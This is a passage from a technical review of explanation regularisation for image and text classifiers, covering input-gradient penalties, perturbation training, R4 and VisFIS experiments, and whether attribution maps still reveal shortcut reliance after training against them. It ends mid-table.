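Training makes a network confident about most of its training images, and the gradients of $p$ and $\log p$ almost vanish for those images. A penalty on either would therefore have little effect after the first stages of training. The summed log-probabilities are a sensible choice for a penalty because they keep nearly the full gradient on confident images. Ross and colleagues chose them because they gave slightly more stable results than the log-probability of the predicted class, though the two performed about equally well. But the penalty is weak on undecided images,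 whose diagnosis the token can most easily change. After squaring, an image at $p = 0.99$ has 24 times the weight of one at $p = 0.6$.

With more than two classes the blind spot is wider. If $g_k$ is the gradient of logit $k$ with respect to $s$, the gradient of the summed log-probabilities over $K$ classes is

$$K\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k g_k - \sum_k p_k g_k\Big)$$

The penalty is zero whenever the plain average of the $g_k$ equals their average weighted by probability. Suppose three diagnoses have probabilities 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, and the gradients on the token are 1, 0 and −1. Both averages are zero, so the penalty is zero, even though the token determines which of the two leading diagnoses the model favors.

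### Flat at every training image

Penalising the margin itself would remove these blind spots, but it would still say nothing about what happens between training images. Suppose the margin depends on the token as

$$m(s) = -2 + 4\,(3s^2 - 2s^3)$$

and the training data contain only $s = 0$ and $s = 1$, because an X-ray either has the token or does not. The derivative is $24s(1-s)$, which is zero at both values. Any function of the margin also has a zero gradient there, so no choice of output helps, and neither does a larger penalty weight. Yet the margin is −2 without the token and 2 with it, and adding the token moves the probability of pneumonia from 0.12 to 0.88.

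The straight line $m(s) = -2 + 4s$ gives the same predictions as the curve on every training image, but its slope is 4 everywhere. At $s=1$ the penalty on the summed log-probabilities is $(1 - 2\times 0.88)^2 \times 4^2$, or about 9.3. With the weight of 1000 that Ross and colleagues mostly used, this adds about 9,300 to the loss for each image. A network can avoid this penalty by not using the token, which makes its training predictions worse, or by replacing the line with the curve, which leaves them unchanged.

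Networks with ReLU units can also do this. Two units are enough to build a step:

$$m(s) = -2 + 20\max(0,\, s-0.4) - 20\max(0,\, s-0.6)$$

This function is flat from 0 to 0.4, rises by 4, and is flat again from 0.6 to 1. A narrower step requires larger weights.

Methods that compare two inputs do better on both functions. Occlusion at $s = 1$ replaces the token with its absence and records a change in the margin of $2 - (-2) = 4$. Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 give the same answer, which for the smooth curve is

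$$(1-0)\int_0^1 24\alpha(1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = 24\Big(\frac12 - \frac13\Big) = 4$$

A developer who trains with an input-gradient penalty and keeps occlusion as a held-out explainer would therefore detect this network's reliance on the token, but only if she applies occlusion to images that contain it. On an X-ray without the token, there is nothing to remove, and both methods give zero for $s$. To find the reliance there, she would have to paste the token in.

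These functions show what the penalty permits, but gradient descent may not find them. In one experiment, Ross and colleagues made 5 × 5 colour images that a network could classify by either of two rules: whether the four corner pixels had the same colour, or whether three pixels in the top row all had different colours. An ordinary network always learned the corner rule. When they penalised gradients on the corners, the largest gradients moved to the top row. That alone is weak evidence that the network changed its rule, because the penalty acts on the gradients themselves, and accuracy is the same under either rule when both are right for every image. But when they penalised both regions, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, as expected if the network could no longer use either rule. They caution that they had to raise the penalty weight to a million to get this result, and that a penalty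 that strong may drown out the ordinary loss.

### Smoothness

The curve and the step avoid the penalty because they change quickly between training points, so a penalty at those points is more likely to work if something else keeps the function smooth. Heo and colleagues make this argument for a Gaussian process, which is easier to analyse than a neural network. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, which the data narrow down. Each input has a length scale $\theta_i$, which is roughly how far that input must move before the function's value changes much. They assume that $1/\theta_i^2$ follows a Gamma distribution with mean $\alpha/\beta$, so a smaller $\alpha/\beta$ favours smoother functions.

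They give the model two inputs, with $x_2$ as the shortcut, and require its derivative with respect to $x_2$ to be exactly zero at every training point, as though an input-gradient penalty had succeeded completely. Their Theorem 1 concerns what happens when the shortcut moves by $\delta$:

$$f(x_1,\,x_2+\delta) - f(x_1,\,x_2) \;\ge\; \frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2x_2^5\big)$$

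The symbol $\Theta$ denotes a quantity that grows in proportion to the expression in brackets. However well the model satisfies the penalty, its output can still change with the shortcut by an amount proportional to $\alpha/\beta$, which is small only if the function is very smooth. The proof multiplies inequalities by coefficients that can be negative, so it is safer to read the formula as a statement about scaling than as a strict lower bound.

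In a deep network, the developer cannot set the smoothness of each feature separately. She can use weight decay, the standard penalty on large parameters, but it also weakens the network's response to the lungs. Heo and colleagues also analyse a two-layer ReLU network whose gradients on the shortcut are zero at all training points. The possible change in this network's output grows with the distance the shortcut moves and with the squared size of the weights.

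They illustrate the problem with points in a plane, where the horizontal position determines the label and the vertical position is irrelevant. A good classifier separates the classes with vertical lines. When they trained a small network with the input-gradient penalty and no weight decay, its boundary was almost vertical at the training points but curved between them. With strong weight decay, the boundary became straight.

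### Training on perturbed images

Instead of limiting the gradient, a developer can perturb the masked pixels and require the network to keep giving the right answer. Heo and colleagues write the loss for one image as

$$\ell(f(x),y) + \gamma\max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x+\epsilon\odot A),\,y\big)$$

Here $A$ is the mask, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, $\kappa$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel, and $\gamma$ is a weight. They approximate the maximum in three ways. The first averages the loss over random noise. The second uses projected gradient descent to search for the most harmful perturbation in small steps. The third, interval bound propagation, passes a range of pixel values through the network and computes a range that is certain to contain the output.

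Their Theorem 2 bounds the effect of the shortcut after such training:

$$|f(x_1,\,x_2+\delta) - f(x_1,\,x_2)| \;\le\; 2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max}$$

$\delta_{\max}$ is the largest distance along $x_2$ from any input to a training point, and $f_{\max}$ is the largest value of the function. $C$, which measures coverage, is the largest distance along $x_2$ from any input to one on which training achieved a low loss. If the network achieves a low loss at $s = 0, 0.2, 0.4$ and so on up to 1, $C$ is 0.1. If it does so everywhere, $C$ is zero and the shortcut has no effect. The developer can therefore shrink the bound by covering more of the shortcut's range, without smoothing the whole function.

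Whether training on perturbed inputs removes a shortcut depends on how large the perturbations are. For the curve above, lowering $s$ from 1 to 0.9 reduces the margin only from 2 to 1.89, so a network trained on changes of that size could keep relying on the token. Heo and colleagues found something similar in photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC archive, where half of the harmless lesions have a coloured patch beside them. When they painted over the patches with the average colour, accuracy on these harmless lesions fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for a network trained with projected gradient descent, and from 98.5% to 81.6% for one trained with interval bounds. Both accuracies after painting varied by about 17 points between runs.

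Random noise can fail for a different reason, which they show with a linear model. The target is a number $y$. The model sees $D$ irrelevant inputs that each equal $y$ exactly in the training data, and one core input that equals $y$ plus noise of variance $1/K$. Training adds independent noise of variance 1 to each of the irrelevant inputs. By their Proposition 1, the fitted weights are

$$w_{\text{irrelevant}} = \frac{1}{D+K} \text{ each}, \qquad w_{\text{core}} = \frac{K}{D+K}$$

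With $D = 90$ and $K = 10$, each irrelevant input gets a weight of 0.01 and the core feature gets 0.1, so the irrelevant inputs together have nine-tenths of the weight. Noise that makes any single pixel useless mostly cancels out when the model averages 90 of them. The average has a variance of 1/90, against 1/10 for the core feature, so the model is right to give it more weight. The same applies to a shortcut that covers half an image.

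If the noise moved all 90 inputs up or down together, averaging over them would not reduce it, and the core feature's weight would rise to $10/11$, or 0.91. This is a reason to shuffle whole regions between images rather than add independent noise to each pixel.

In the linear example with a squared-error loss, independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on the irrelevant inputs is equivalent to an input-gradient penalty of strength $\sigma^2$, because the noise adds $\sigma^2\sum_d w_d^2$ to the average loss and the weights of a linear model are its input gradients. The core feature has a weight of 0.1 at strength 1, 0.9 at strength 81, and 0.99 at strength 1000. A developer can easily set a penalty weight of 1000, but noise with that variance would far exceed the range of real pixel values. This is an advantage of the penalty for a linear model, where flat spots cannot occur. For a nonlinear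 model, noise of a realistic size has the advantage that it tests the network's predictions at some distance from the training image.

### Combining the two

Since the penalty controls the gradient at the training image and perturbations control the predictions near that image, Heo and colleagues add both terms to the loss. They tested this on a harder version of Decoy-MNIST, in which half of each image is a decoy whose colour reveals the digit, and the digit and the decoy swap places at random. They also used ISIC and a set of leaf photographs. The task with the leaf photographs is to detect disease, and the shortcut is the nutrient solution behind the leaf. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

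| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Leaves | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Random noise | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Projected gradient descent | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Interval bounds | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| Gradient descent and penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| Interval bounds and penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

The gain on Decoy-MNIST is very large, and it depended on both the penalty and the perturbations. Cutting the weight of the penalty from 1 to 0.0001 lowered worst-group accuracy from 95.8% to 57.2%, and instead cutting the radius of the perturbations from 3 to 0.1 lowered it to 30.0%. The gains on the other two sets were modest, and on the leaves the penalty slightly worsened the result of projected gradient descent. When a larger network was fine-tuned on a small part of Salient ImageNet, a set of photographs with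 masks for relevant and irrelevant regions, the penalty alone reduced accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%, while combining it with perturbations kept accuracy at 94.6%.

The gradients help to explain the result on Decoy-MNIST. In the network trained with the penalty alone, the gradient on the decoy was 26% as large as the gradient on the digit, compared with 5% in the network trained with interval bounds. The penalty had shrunk both gradients, so the network was still fairly sensitive to the decoy relative to the digit, even though its median gradient on the decoy was only 0.0023, against 6.7 for the other network. An auditor who compares raw gradients between two networks could therefore pick the worse one.

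They also added noise to the backgrounds of the leaf test images. With weak noise, worst-group accuracy was 66.1% for the penalised network and 67.2% for the network trained with both the penalty and projected gradient descent. With the strongest noise, it fell to 34.8% and 50.8%, respectively. The penalty protected the network against small changes to the background but much less against large ones, as expected from the argument about locality.

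Replacing the input gradient with a better attribution method did not solve the problem. Integrated gradients would detect the flat spots in the example above, but penalizing integrated gradients gave a worst-group accuracy of only 17.6% on Decoy-MNIST. Adding projected gradient descent raised it to 62.1%.

### Penalising the gradient in a neighbourhood

A more direct answer to the flat spots is to penalise the gradient around each training image as well as at it. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, propose this under the name R4, short for "robustly right for the right reasons". Their loss is

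$$\ell(f(x),y) + \lambda\max_{\|\xi\|\le\epsilon}\big\|A\odot\nabla_x f(x+A\odot\xi)\big\|_2$$

The second term is the largest gradient on the masked pixels that training can find by changing those pixels by at most $\epsilon$. For the earlier curve, with $s$ between 0 and 1, the largest slope found is 2.16 within a radius of 0.1 and 6, the curve's maximum, within a radius of 0.5. A zero gradient at the training points therefore no longer hides the network's reliance on the masked pixels. The two-unit step is harder to detect. It is flat for 0.4 on either side, so a search within a radius of 0.3 finds only zero gradients.

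If the masked gradient never exceeds $\delta^*$ in the neighbourhood, they conclude that changing the masked pixels changes the output by a limited amount:

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \;\le\; \delta^*\epsilon\,\big(1+\tfrac12\epsilon\big)$$

The proof assumes that a bounded gradient implies a bounded second derivative, which is false in general. The function $\sin(1000s)/1000$ never has a slope above 1, but its second derivative reaches 1000. The conclusion still holds in a stronger form. Along a straight line, a function changes by at most its steepest slope times the distance, so a slope of at most $\delta^*$ over a distance $\epsilon$ gives a change of at most $\delta^*\epsilon$. If the neighbourhoods around $s = 0$ and $s = 1$ meet in the middle, flipping the token changes the output by at most $\delta^*$.

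The bound applies only to the output that $f$ represents. If $f$ is only the pneumonia logit, the shifted network from the first example has zero gradient on the token in neighbourhoods of any size, even though its predictions depend on the token. A useful guarantee has to cover the margin or all the logits.

Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it. Rand-R4 takes the worst of several random samples, and Adv-R4 searches by gradient steps. Both can underestimate the maximum. Cert-R4 uses interval bounds, which never underestimate it but can be far too high. As the paper writes them, all three formulas measure how much the gradient changes within the neighbourhood, not how large it is. The straight line $m(s) = -2+4s$ has the same gradient everywhere, so its penalty under those formulas would be zero. The bound would follow only if the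 formulas were combined with a penalty on the gradient at the image itself.

The six datasets in the experiments were ISIC, the leaves, Salient ImageNet, Decoy-MNIST with a small corner patch, a version of a skin-lesion dataset with similar coloured patches, and a set of film reviews. The small patch is much easier to ignore than half an image, and the plain penalty does much better on it than in Heo and colleagues' experiments. The table gives the worst-group error rate, in percent, for four of the datasets.

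| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Decoy skin lesions | ISIC | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.6 | 51.6 | 48.3 | 47.5 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 14.6 | 31.7 | 37.0 | 35.2 |
| Interval bounds and penalty | 12.0 | 29.9 | 29.1 | 24.0 |
| Rand-R4 | 11.1 | 30.5 | 21.9 | 33.6 |
| Adv-R4 | 10.5 | 29.5 | 33.4 | 20.8 |
| Cert-R4 | 5.3 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 17.8 |

Cert-R4 has the lowest error on three of the four. Some of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 9 points for Cert-R4 on ISIC and 21 points for the plain penalty on the leaves.

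In the film reviews, every positive training review began with the word "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah", while each test review contained one of these words at random. A language model with ordinary training got almost every review in the worst group wrong. The plain penalty reduced the error in that group to 35.3%, and Adv-R4 reduced it to 17.0%. Ghitu and colleagues report no Cert-R4 results for the two largest networks, which were used for the film reviews and Salient ImageNet. Interval bounds become loose as networks grow.

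To check how much of the benefit came from the masks, they also varied the share of training images with masks and the strength of the weight decay on Decoy-MNIST. The accuracy of the plain penalty, the combined method and Adv-R4 hardly depended on the share of images with masks, but it dropped when the weight decay moved away from its best value. Cert-R4, by contrast, worked at any level of weight decay and collapsed only when there were no masks. This fits the theorem about smoothness, and it means that weight decay may account for some of the success of earlier attribution losses.

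### Whether the map becomes evidence again

Better error rates are a good reason to use a more robust penalty, but an auditor also needs evidence that a network trained with it is unlikely to produce a clean map while still relying on the shortcut. Neither set of experiments was designed to test this. Researchers already know that a network's maps can change greatly while its accuracy hardly changes.

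Srinivas and Fleuret give some support to defenders of penalties. They trained a CIFAR-100 image classifier with a penalty on the gradient over the whole image, which lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 76.6%. They then took the pixels with the lowest relevance in each network's attribution map and replaced them with the image's average colour. The penalised network lost less accuracy than the ordinary one, either because its maps identified unimportant pixels more reliably or because it was more robust to the damage. To separate these explanations, they tested the ordinary network on images with pixels replaced according to each network's maps. It kept more accuracy with the penalised network's maps.

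That is good news about the quality of the maps but a problem for an audit. If one network's map explains a second network better than the second network's own map does, the first map probably carries a lot of information about the images and less about the habits of a particular network. Srinivas and Fleuret similarly conclude that logit gradients reflect a model of the data hidden inside the classifier. They advise against using these gradients to interpret predictions or, if there is no alternative, recommend using them only with networks trained in this way. Their penalty also treated every pixel alike, whereas a masked penalty lowers the gradient on the token, where the auditor will look.

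Heo and colleagues used SmoothGrad, which averages the input gradient over noisy copies of an image, to draw heatmaps for two networks from the leaf experiments. For the network trained with the input-gradient penalty, all the highlighted pixels lay on the leaf, even though strong background noise badly reduced its accuracy. The other network was trained with a penalty on contextual decomposition, an attribution method that estimates how much a group of pixels contributes to the output. Its worst-group accuracy was 54.2%, no better than with ordinary training, and SmoothGrad showed that it still relied mainly on the nutrient solution. The comparison rests on three images per network, but it fits the idea that an explainer stays useful if it differs enough from the one that training optimized.

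Certified methods can give an interval bound on the margin that covers every change to the masked pixels within a stated range, so training cannot make the bound small without also making the margin insensitive to those changes. A valid bound is therefore not subject to the Goodhart effect in the way a heatmap is, and an auditor can recompute the bound. But it may be too loose to use. On the leaves, Cert-R4 had the lowest error, yet the certified range of the gradient on the background was still about 89 units wide, against 0.9 on Decoy-MNIST. A bound on small pixel changes also does not cover removing the whole token, unless the range is wide enough to include that removal.

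The penalty does not directly constrain the gradient outside the mask, so a heatmap can still reveal a shortcut there that nobody marked. Ghitu and colleagues warn that a network kept from using one shortcut may rely more on others. If the hospital masks the token and the network starts relying on the letters printed beside it, the map could still show the letters. The auditor can test how far to trust a dark patch over the token by occluding the token or by pasting another hospital's token into the X-ray.

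## Experiments with planted shortcuts: attribution losses against data augmentation

The examples in the previous section prove that a network can satisfy a gradient penalty and keep its shortcut. They don't show how often this happens, or whether changing the training images would work better. To find out, Dembinsky and colleagues planted shortcuts and measured both the behaviour and the attribution maps of the networks they trained. They compared two attribution losses with two ways of altering the training images, using the same networks and masks for all four.

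### Clothes pasted onto photographs

To make each image, the experimenters took a picture of a clothing item from Fashion-MNIST, resized and rotated it, and pasted it at a random place on a photograph from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The network has to name the item, which belongs to one of ten classes. Because the experimenters pasted the item in, they know which pixels belong to it, and these pixels form the mask.

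The experiments use three kinds of planted shortcut, one at a time. The first is a coloured square in the upper left corner, imitating the markers found in medical images. The second is the subject of the background photograph, so that a given type of clothing mostly appears on one type of scene. The third is a colour tint over the whole image, like the differences between images from sites with different equipment. In the training images, the shortcut matches the item's class with probability $p$, which is 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. At 0.95, the shortcut doesn't match the class in about 1,000 of the 20,000 training images. One test set of 5,000 images keeps the same $p$, and another assigns the shortcut at random, so that it matches the class 10% of the time.

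They trained two networks on these images, a convolutional network (ResNet18) trained from scratch and a transformer (ViT-B/16) pretrained on ImageNet. The figures below come from ResNet18 unless stated otherwise. The transformer did better without any correction, which left less to repair, but the broad conclusions were the same.

### Four additions to the loss

Each network minimises cross-entropy plus a weight $\lambda$ times one of four extra terms. These terms come from VisFIS, a method that Ying, Hase and Bansal published in 2022.

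Sufficiency and Uncertainty alter the images. For Sufficiency, the network also sees a copy $x_e$ of each image with everything except the clothing item replaced by the average background colour, and it has to name the item there too. For Uncertainty, it sees a copy $x_u$ in which a disc covers the item, and it has to give all ten classes the same probability:

$$L_{\text{Suff}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x_e),\,y\big), \qquad L_{\text{Unc}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x_u),\,\text{uniform}\big)$$

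CE is cross-entropy, and KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The disc is there because a shoe-shaped hole would reveal the shoe.

The attribution losses Invariance and Alignment both take the absolute input gradient for the correct class and scale the resulting map $\xi$ to sum to 1. The mask $E$ is 1 on the item and 0 elsewhere.

$$L_{\text{Inv}} = \sum_i \xi_i\,(1-E_i), \qquad L_{\text{Align}} = 1 - \cos(\xi,\,E)$$

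Invariance is the share of the map that lies outside the item. Alignment is stricter, because it is zero only when the map covers the item evenly and nothing else. If a network recognised a shoe by a quarter of the shoe's pixels, with equal gradients there and none elsewhere, the cosine would be 0.5 and so would the alignment loss, even though the network ignored the background.

Unlike the penalty of Ross and colleagues, invariance depends on the share of the gradient that falls outside the item, not on the size of the gradient there. If the gradients add up to 4 on the item and 4 outside it, the loss is 0.5. Raising the total on the item to 36 cuts the loss to 0.1 but leaves the network exactly as sensitive to the shortcut. Sufficiency also has a weakness, because the original images stay in the training set and still reward the network for using the shortcut. Shuffling the backgrounds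 between images would have removed that reward, but the experiment did not include shuffling.

### Accuracy with a random shortcut

With ordinary training, the models learned the planted shortcuts. As $p$ rose, accuracy improved on the test images that kept the shortcut and fell on those where it was random, most of all for the square and the tint. The four terms could help only where the model had learned a shortcut, so none of them made a noticeable difference on images without one, and the gains at $p = 0.5$ were small.

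Where the shortcut was strong, Sufficiency gave the clearest gains for the square and the backgrounds. Altering the images raised accuracy on the random-shortcut test by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with at most 1.6 points for the attribution losses. Uncertainty rarely helped, possibly because the disc appears only in the altered copies, so a network can learn to make uncertain predictions whenever it detects a disc and keep using the shortcut in every other image.

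Sufficiency helped much less against the tint than against the corner square, because cutting the item out of its background removes the square but leaves the item tinted. The attribution losses came closer to Sufficiency on the tint, though their gains were small and uneven. The benefits of the four terms did not add up when they were combined, and the combination often lowered accuracy considerably on images that kept the shortcut. Lower accuracy on those images is not a failure in itself, because a network that stops using a valid hint will do worse wherever the hint still works.

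These gains are probably slightly inflated. According to their main text, Dembinsky and colleagues tried five values of $\lambda$ and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the random-shortcut test set, which is also the set they report. (Their appendix describes tuning on the validation set instead.) If a method had no effect and chance alone moved its measured gain by about 1 point, independently for each $\lambda$, the best of five gains would average about 1.2 points. The attribution losses' gain of 1.6 points is uncomfortably close to that, while 4.8 is harder to explain by selection.

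### Images with only the item or only the shortcut

Accuracy on shifted data is an indirect sign of what a network uses, so they also tested each network on two kinds of stripped-down image. One shows the item on a plain background. The other shows only the shortcut, which now always matches the class, so a network that relied on it entirely would score 100%. The difference between the two accuracies,

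$$\Phi = A_{\text{item only}} - A_{\text{shortcut only}},$$

is positive when the item counts for more.

Without correction, the networks trained with the square relied mainly on it, even at $p = 0.5$. With backgrounds and tints, the networks relied mainly on the item at low $p$ and on the shortcut at high $p$. Sufficiency moved the networks towards the item most reliably, again for the square and for strongly linked backgrounds. Invariance and Alignment did so only in some settings. Uncertainty sometimes lowered accuracy on the shortcut alone, but accuracy on the item alone often fell too.

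This test favours Sufficiency, which adds images of items on plain backgrounds to training, so some of its gain may come from familiarity with the format. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment with birds, a network did well on grey backgrounds and much worse on real ones, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. Accuracy on the shortcut alone is a fairer measure, and by that measure the shortcut also became less dominant after training with Sufficiency. The gains on ordinary images with a random shortcut are further evidence, so the conclusion that Sufficiency changed the networks' behaviour more than the attribution losses did seems sound.

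### Which maps became cleaner

The order of the methods reversed when Dembinsky and colleagues evaluated the attribution maps. They measured plausibility mainly by Importance Mass, the share of the attribution that falls on the item. Invariance and Alignment raised it most, by up to 14 points on average, while Sufficiency raised it modestly and Uncertainty did not raise it consistently. These results used the $\lambda$ chosen for accuracy; choosing it for plausibility made the gains from the attribution losses more consistent.

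The maps came from six explainers. The input gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients use derivatives, while occlusion, LIME and SHAP change the input and measure how the output changes. SHAP resembles LIME but weights the combinations of switched-off regions by a rule from game theory. Only the input gradient had been part of the training loss. The gains carried over well to SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, but much less to occlusion, LIME and SHAP.

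Suppose a developer has penalised the input gradient and the auditor checks the network with integrated gradients as a held-out explainer. Although the penalty did not target integrated gradients, the method adds up the same derivatives at other points, and the training has improved its maps as well. Agreement between the two maps is therefore weak confirmation. Occlusion is a better held-out explainer because it measures changes in the output directly.

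The smaller gains under occlusion, LIME and SHAP have two possible causes. The networks' behaviour may have changed less than their gradients did, which fits the accuracy results. The explainers are also coarse. Occlusion covered 12 × 12 blocks of pixels, and LIME and SHAP divided each image into about 32 regions, so some of the score will fall outside the item however the network works. Only the first cause would count against attribution losses. The experiment also used only one explainer in training, and a loss built on occlusion or Grad-CAM might transfer differently to other explainers.

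### Faithfulness and the DDS score

They measured faithfulness with the Decaying Degradation Score (DDS), whose formula appears in the first section. It compares how long a prediction holds when the lowest-scoring pixels are removed first with how long it holds when the highest-scoring pixels are removed first. Pixels are removed 5% at a time, and the weight falls from 1 at the first step to 0.17 at the tenth and almost nothing at the last. The weights sum to about 5.5, so that is the highest possible score.

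Suppose the prediction changes at the third step when the highest-scoring pixels are altered first, but stays the same for ten steps when the lowest-scoring pixels are altered first. The two runs differ at steps 3 to 10, and the weights of those steps add up to 3.3. The score concerns the decision the network actually made, whether or not it was correct. A network that relies on the coloured square can therefore score very well if its map highlights the square.

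The attribution losses raised DDS in some settings, mostly for gradient-based explainers, but far less regularly than they raised plausibility. Sufficiency often lowered DDS. With backgrounds at $p = 0.95$, Sufficiency improved accuracy on the random-shortcut test and shifted the network towards the item, yet DDS fell for all six explainers. A data-level fix can therefore improve the network while making the maps worse at ranking what the network responds to, even when the maps themselves are not optimized.

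Dembinsky and colleagues explain the fall with another case, the square at $p = 0.95$ with all four terms combined. Accuracy improved, the network relied more on the item and less on the square, and the maps moved onto the item, but DDS still fell. They think training moved the explanation towards the item further than it moved the network's behaviour, so the new map looked better but matched the network's remaining sensitivities less well. The old map had been faithful because it showed the square that the network was using. This account fits a combination that includes attribution losses, but it fits Sufficiency less easily, since that term does not act on the map directly.

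The formula suggests another reason why DDS could decrease for the square. A fix that moves a network from a small shortcut to a large core feature may lower DDS without making the map any worse. For example, suppose two networks have maps that rank the pixels perfectly. The first relies on a square smaller than 5% of the image, so removing it at the first step changes the prediction, and the score is about 5.5. The second relies on a clothing item that fills 20% of the image, and it can still recognise the item after three steps. The first three weights add up to 2.6, so its score is at most 2.9.

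But by the same arithmetic, DDS should have risen when the shortcut was a background that fills most of the image, and it fell there too. Repeating the test with random noise instead of a plain fill gave similar results, so the choice of fill probably didn't cause the drop. The most likely explanation for the drop with backgrounds is still some real loss of faithfulness after Sufficiency.

Faithfulness scores that work by removing parts of an image can change with the fill value, the way the image is divided into regions and the order of removal, according to Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. On their brain scans, three such scores disagreed about which of two networks had the more faithful maps. A developer who relies on maps after fixing a shortcut through training data should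 therefore test them again on the repaired network, preferably by planting a known shortcut and checking whether the map shows it.

### Where a gradient penalty matched counterexamples

In some experiments, attribution losses did as well as changing the data. *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting, 2023) used the handwritten digits with grey corner patches that Ross and colleagues had designed, and measured accuracy and four kinds of attribution map. (XIL stands for explanatory interactive learning, in which people correct a model's explanations.) The paper's wrong-reason score is the percentage of the patch that a map highlights after the map is scaled and thresholded.

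The table compares an uncorrected network with three repaired ones. Teso and Kersting's counterexamples are a data-level fix because they are added to the training set. All figures are percentages, and the last four rows give the wrong-reason score, for which lower is better.

| | Uncorrected | Input-gradient penalty | Grad-CAM penalty | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 78.9 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 98.9 |
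| Input gradient | 23.1 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 7.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 41.3 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 19.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 38.7 | 13.3 | 1.5 | 14.7 |
| LIME | 59.8 | 32.1 | 33.3 | 36.9 |

A network trained on digits without patches also scored 98.8%, so the penalty and the counterexamples both removed the shortcut almost completely. On a second dataset, with clothing instead of digits, the penalty raised the score from 58.3% to 89.4%, and the counterexamples raised it to 87.7%.

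The maps show the same pattern that Dembinsky and colleagues found. Penalising the input gradient emptied the input-gradient and integrated-gradients maps, while Grad-CAM and LIME still highlighted part of the patch. These remaining highlights seem more likely to be false alarms, although Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the penalised network still relies on wrong reasons. The accuracy figures don't support their conclusion, since the network does as well with random patches as another network does without any patches. LIME also highlights 37% of the patch in the network repaired with counterexamples, which has the best accuracy in the table. The study gives no wrong-reason scores for networks trained without patches, so an auditor who finds a LIME score of 35% cannot tell whether that is normal.

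They recommend penalising several maps at once. Penalising the input gradient and Grad-CAM together brought the scores for the first three explainers down to about 3% or less, with LIME at 29.6% and accuracy still at 98.1%. This has a drawback for audits that they don't discuss, because the auditor can no longer hold back any explainer used in the loss.

The attribution penalty worked much better here than in the clothing experiment with photographic backgrounds, perhaps because the one here limits the size of the gradient on the patch, whereas Invariance limits only the share of attribution outside the item. The strength of the penalty may matter too. Dembinsky and colleagues found that their Invariance term was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the classification loss, while Ross and colleagues advised keeping the two at a similar magnitude. Dembinsky and colleagues reply that even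 a small $\lambda$ shifted the maps and that larger values then added little. If so, the networks learned to produce the required maps early and easily, as critics of attribution losses would expect.

The strongest evidence for the penalty comes from experiments with imperfect masks. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, a 2022 comparison of the same methods, tested masks that cover only part of the patch. The table gives the gain in test accuracy over the uncorrected network, in percentage points.

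| Masks | Penalty, digits | Counterexamples, digits | Penalty, clothing | Counterexamples, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +19.9 | +20.0 | +31.1 | +29.4 |
| Incomplete | +19.6 | +6.7 | +24.2 | +3.4 |
| Arbitrary | +3.3 | +0.3 | +1.4 | −1.2 |

When the masks are incomplete, the counterexamples still contain part of the original patch, and its shade reveals the class. Incomplete masks hurt the penalty much less, probably because a convolutional network processes all parts of the patch with the same filters, so reducing its sensitivity to one part also reduces it elsewhere. The penalty needed masks for only a few dozen images, while counterexamples needed considerably more. A hospital that can mark only fifty X-rays, and only roughly, therefore has good reason to prefer the penalty.

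The row for arbitrary masks is a useful check, since a method that uses the masks should gain little from meaningless ones. The penalty on contextual decomposition gained 17.8 points on the digits with arbitrary masks and 18.2 with correct ones, so its benefit can't have come from what the masks showed.

The same comparison included photographs of skin lesions, some with coloured patches beside them. No method improved accuracy there, but the Grad-CAM penalty cut the share of the patch that Grad-CAM highlighted from 35.2% to 0.9%. The researchers took the lower scores as proof that the methods work, but a clean map from the explainer that the loss optimized is poor evidence of this unless the network's behaviour also changes. In a more encouraging result, the Grad-CAM map of a network trained with the input-gradient penalty highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, a shortcut that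 nobody had marked. Grad-CAM had played no part in that network's training.

Ghitu and colleagues, whose robust penalties did well in the previous section, did not compare them with training on foreground-only or shuffled images. The closest method they tested was training with interval bounds alone, which uses no attribution map. Compared with the plain input-gradient penalty, its worst-group accuracy was 1.8 points lower on the digits, 6.6 points higher on the ISIC skin lesions and 7.6 points higher on the leaves. Results varied so much between runs that neither method was clearly better.

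### Attention maps in text classifiers

A network can also satisfy an attribution loss by changing only the part of itself that the map covers. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) looked for this in classifiers that judge whether a film review is positive. People had marked the words that justify each label, and the loss rewarded maps that matched these marks.

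The attribution map in the loss was the attention in the network's top layer, meaning the weights this layer gives to each word. The same networks were then measured with explainers that follow information through all the layers. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights from layer to layer, while ALTI and DecompX also account for the size of the signals each layer passes on. The plausibility figures in the table are AUC scores, here the chance, in percent, that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one. The last two columns give the F1 score, a measure of classification performance that balances missed cases against false alarms, on reviews like the training data and on a different set of film reviews.

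| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | ALTI | DecompX | F1, same source | F1, other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
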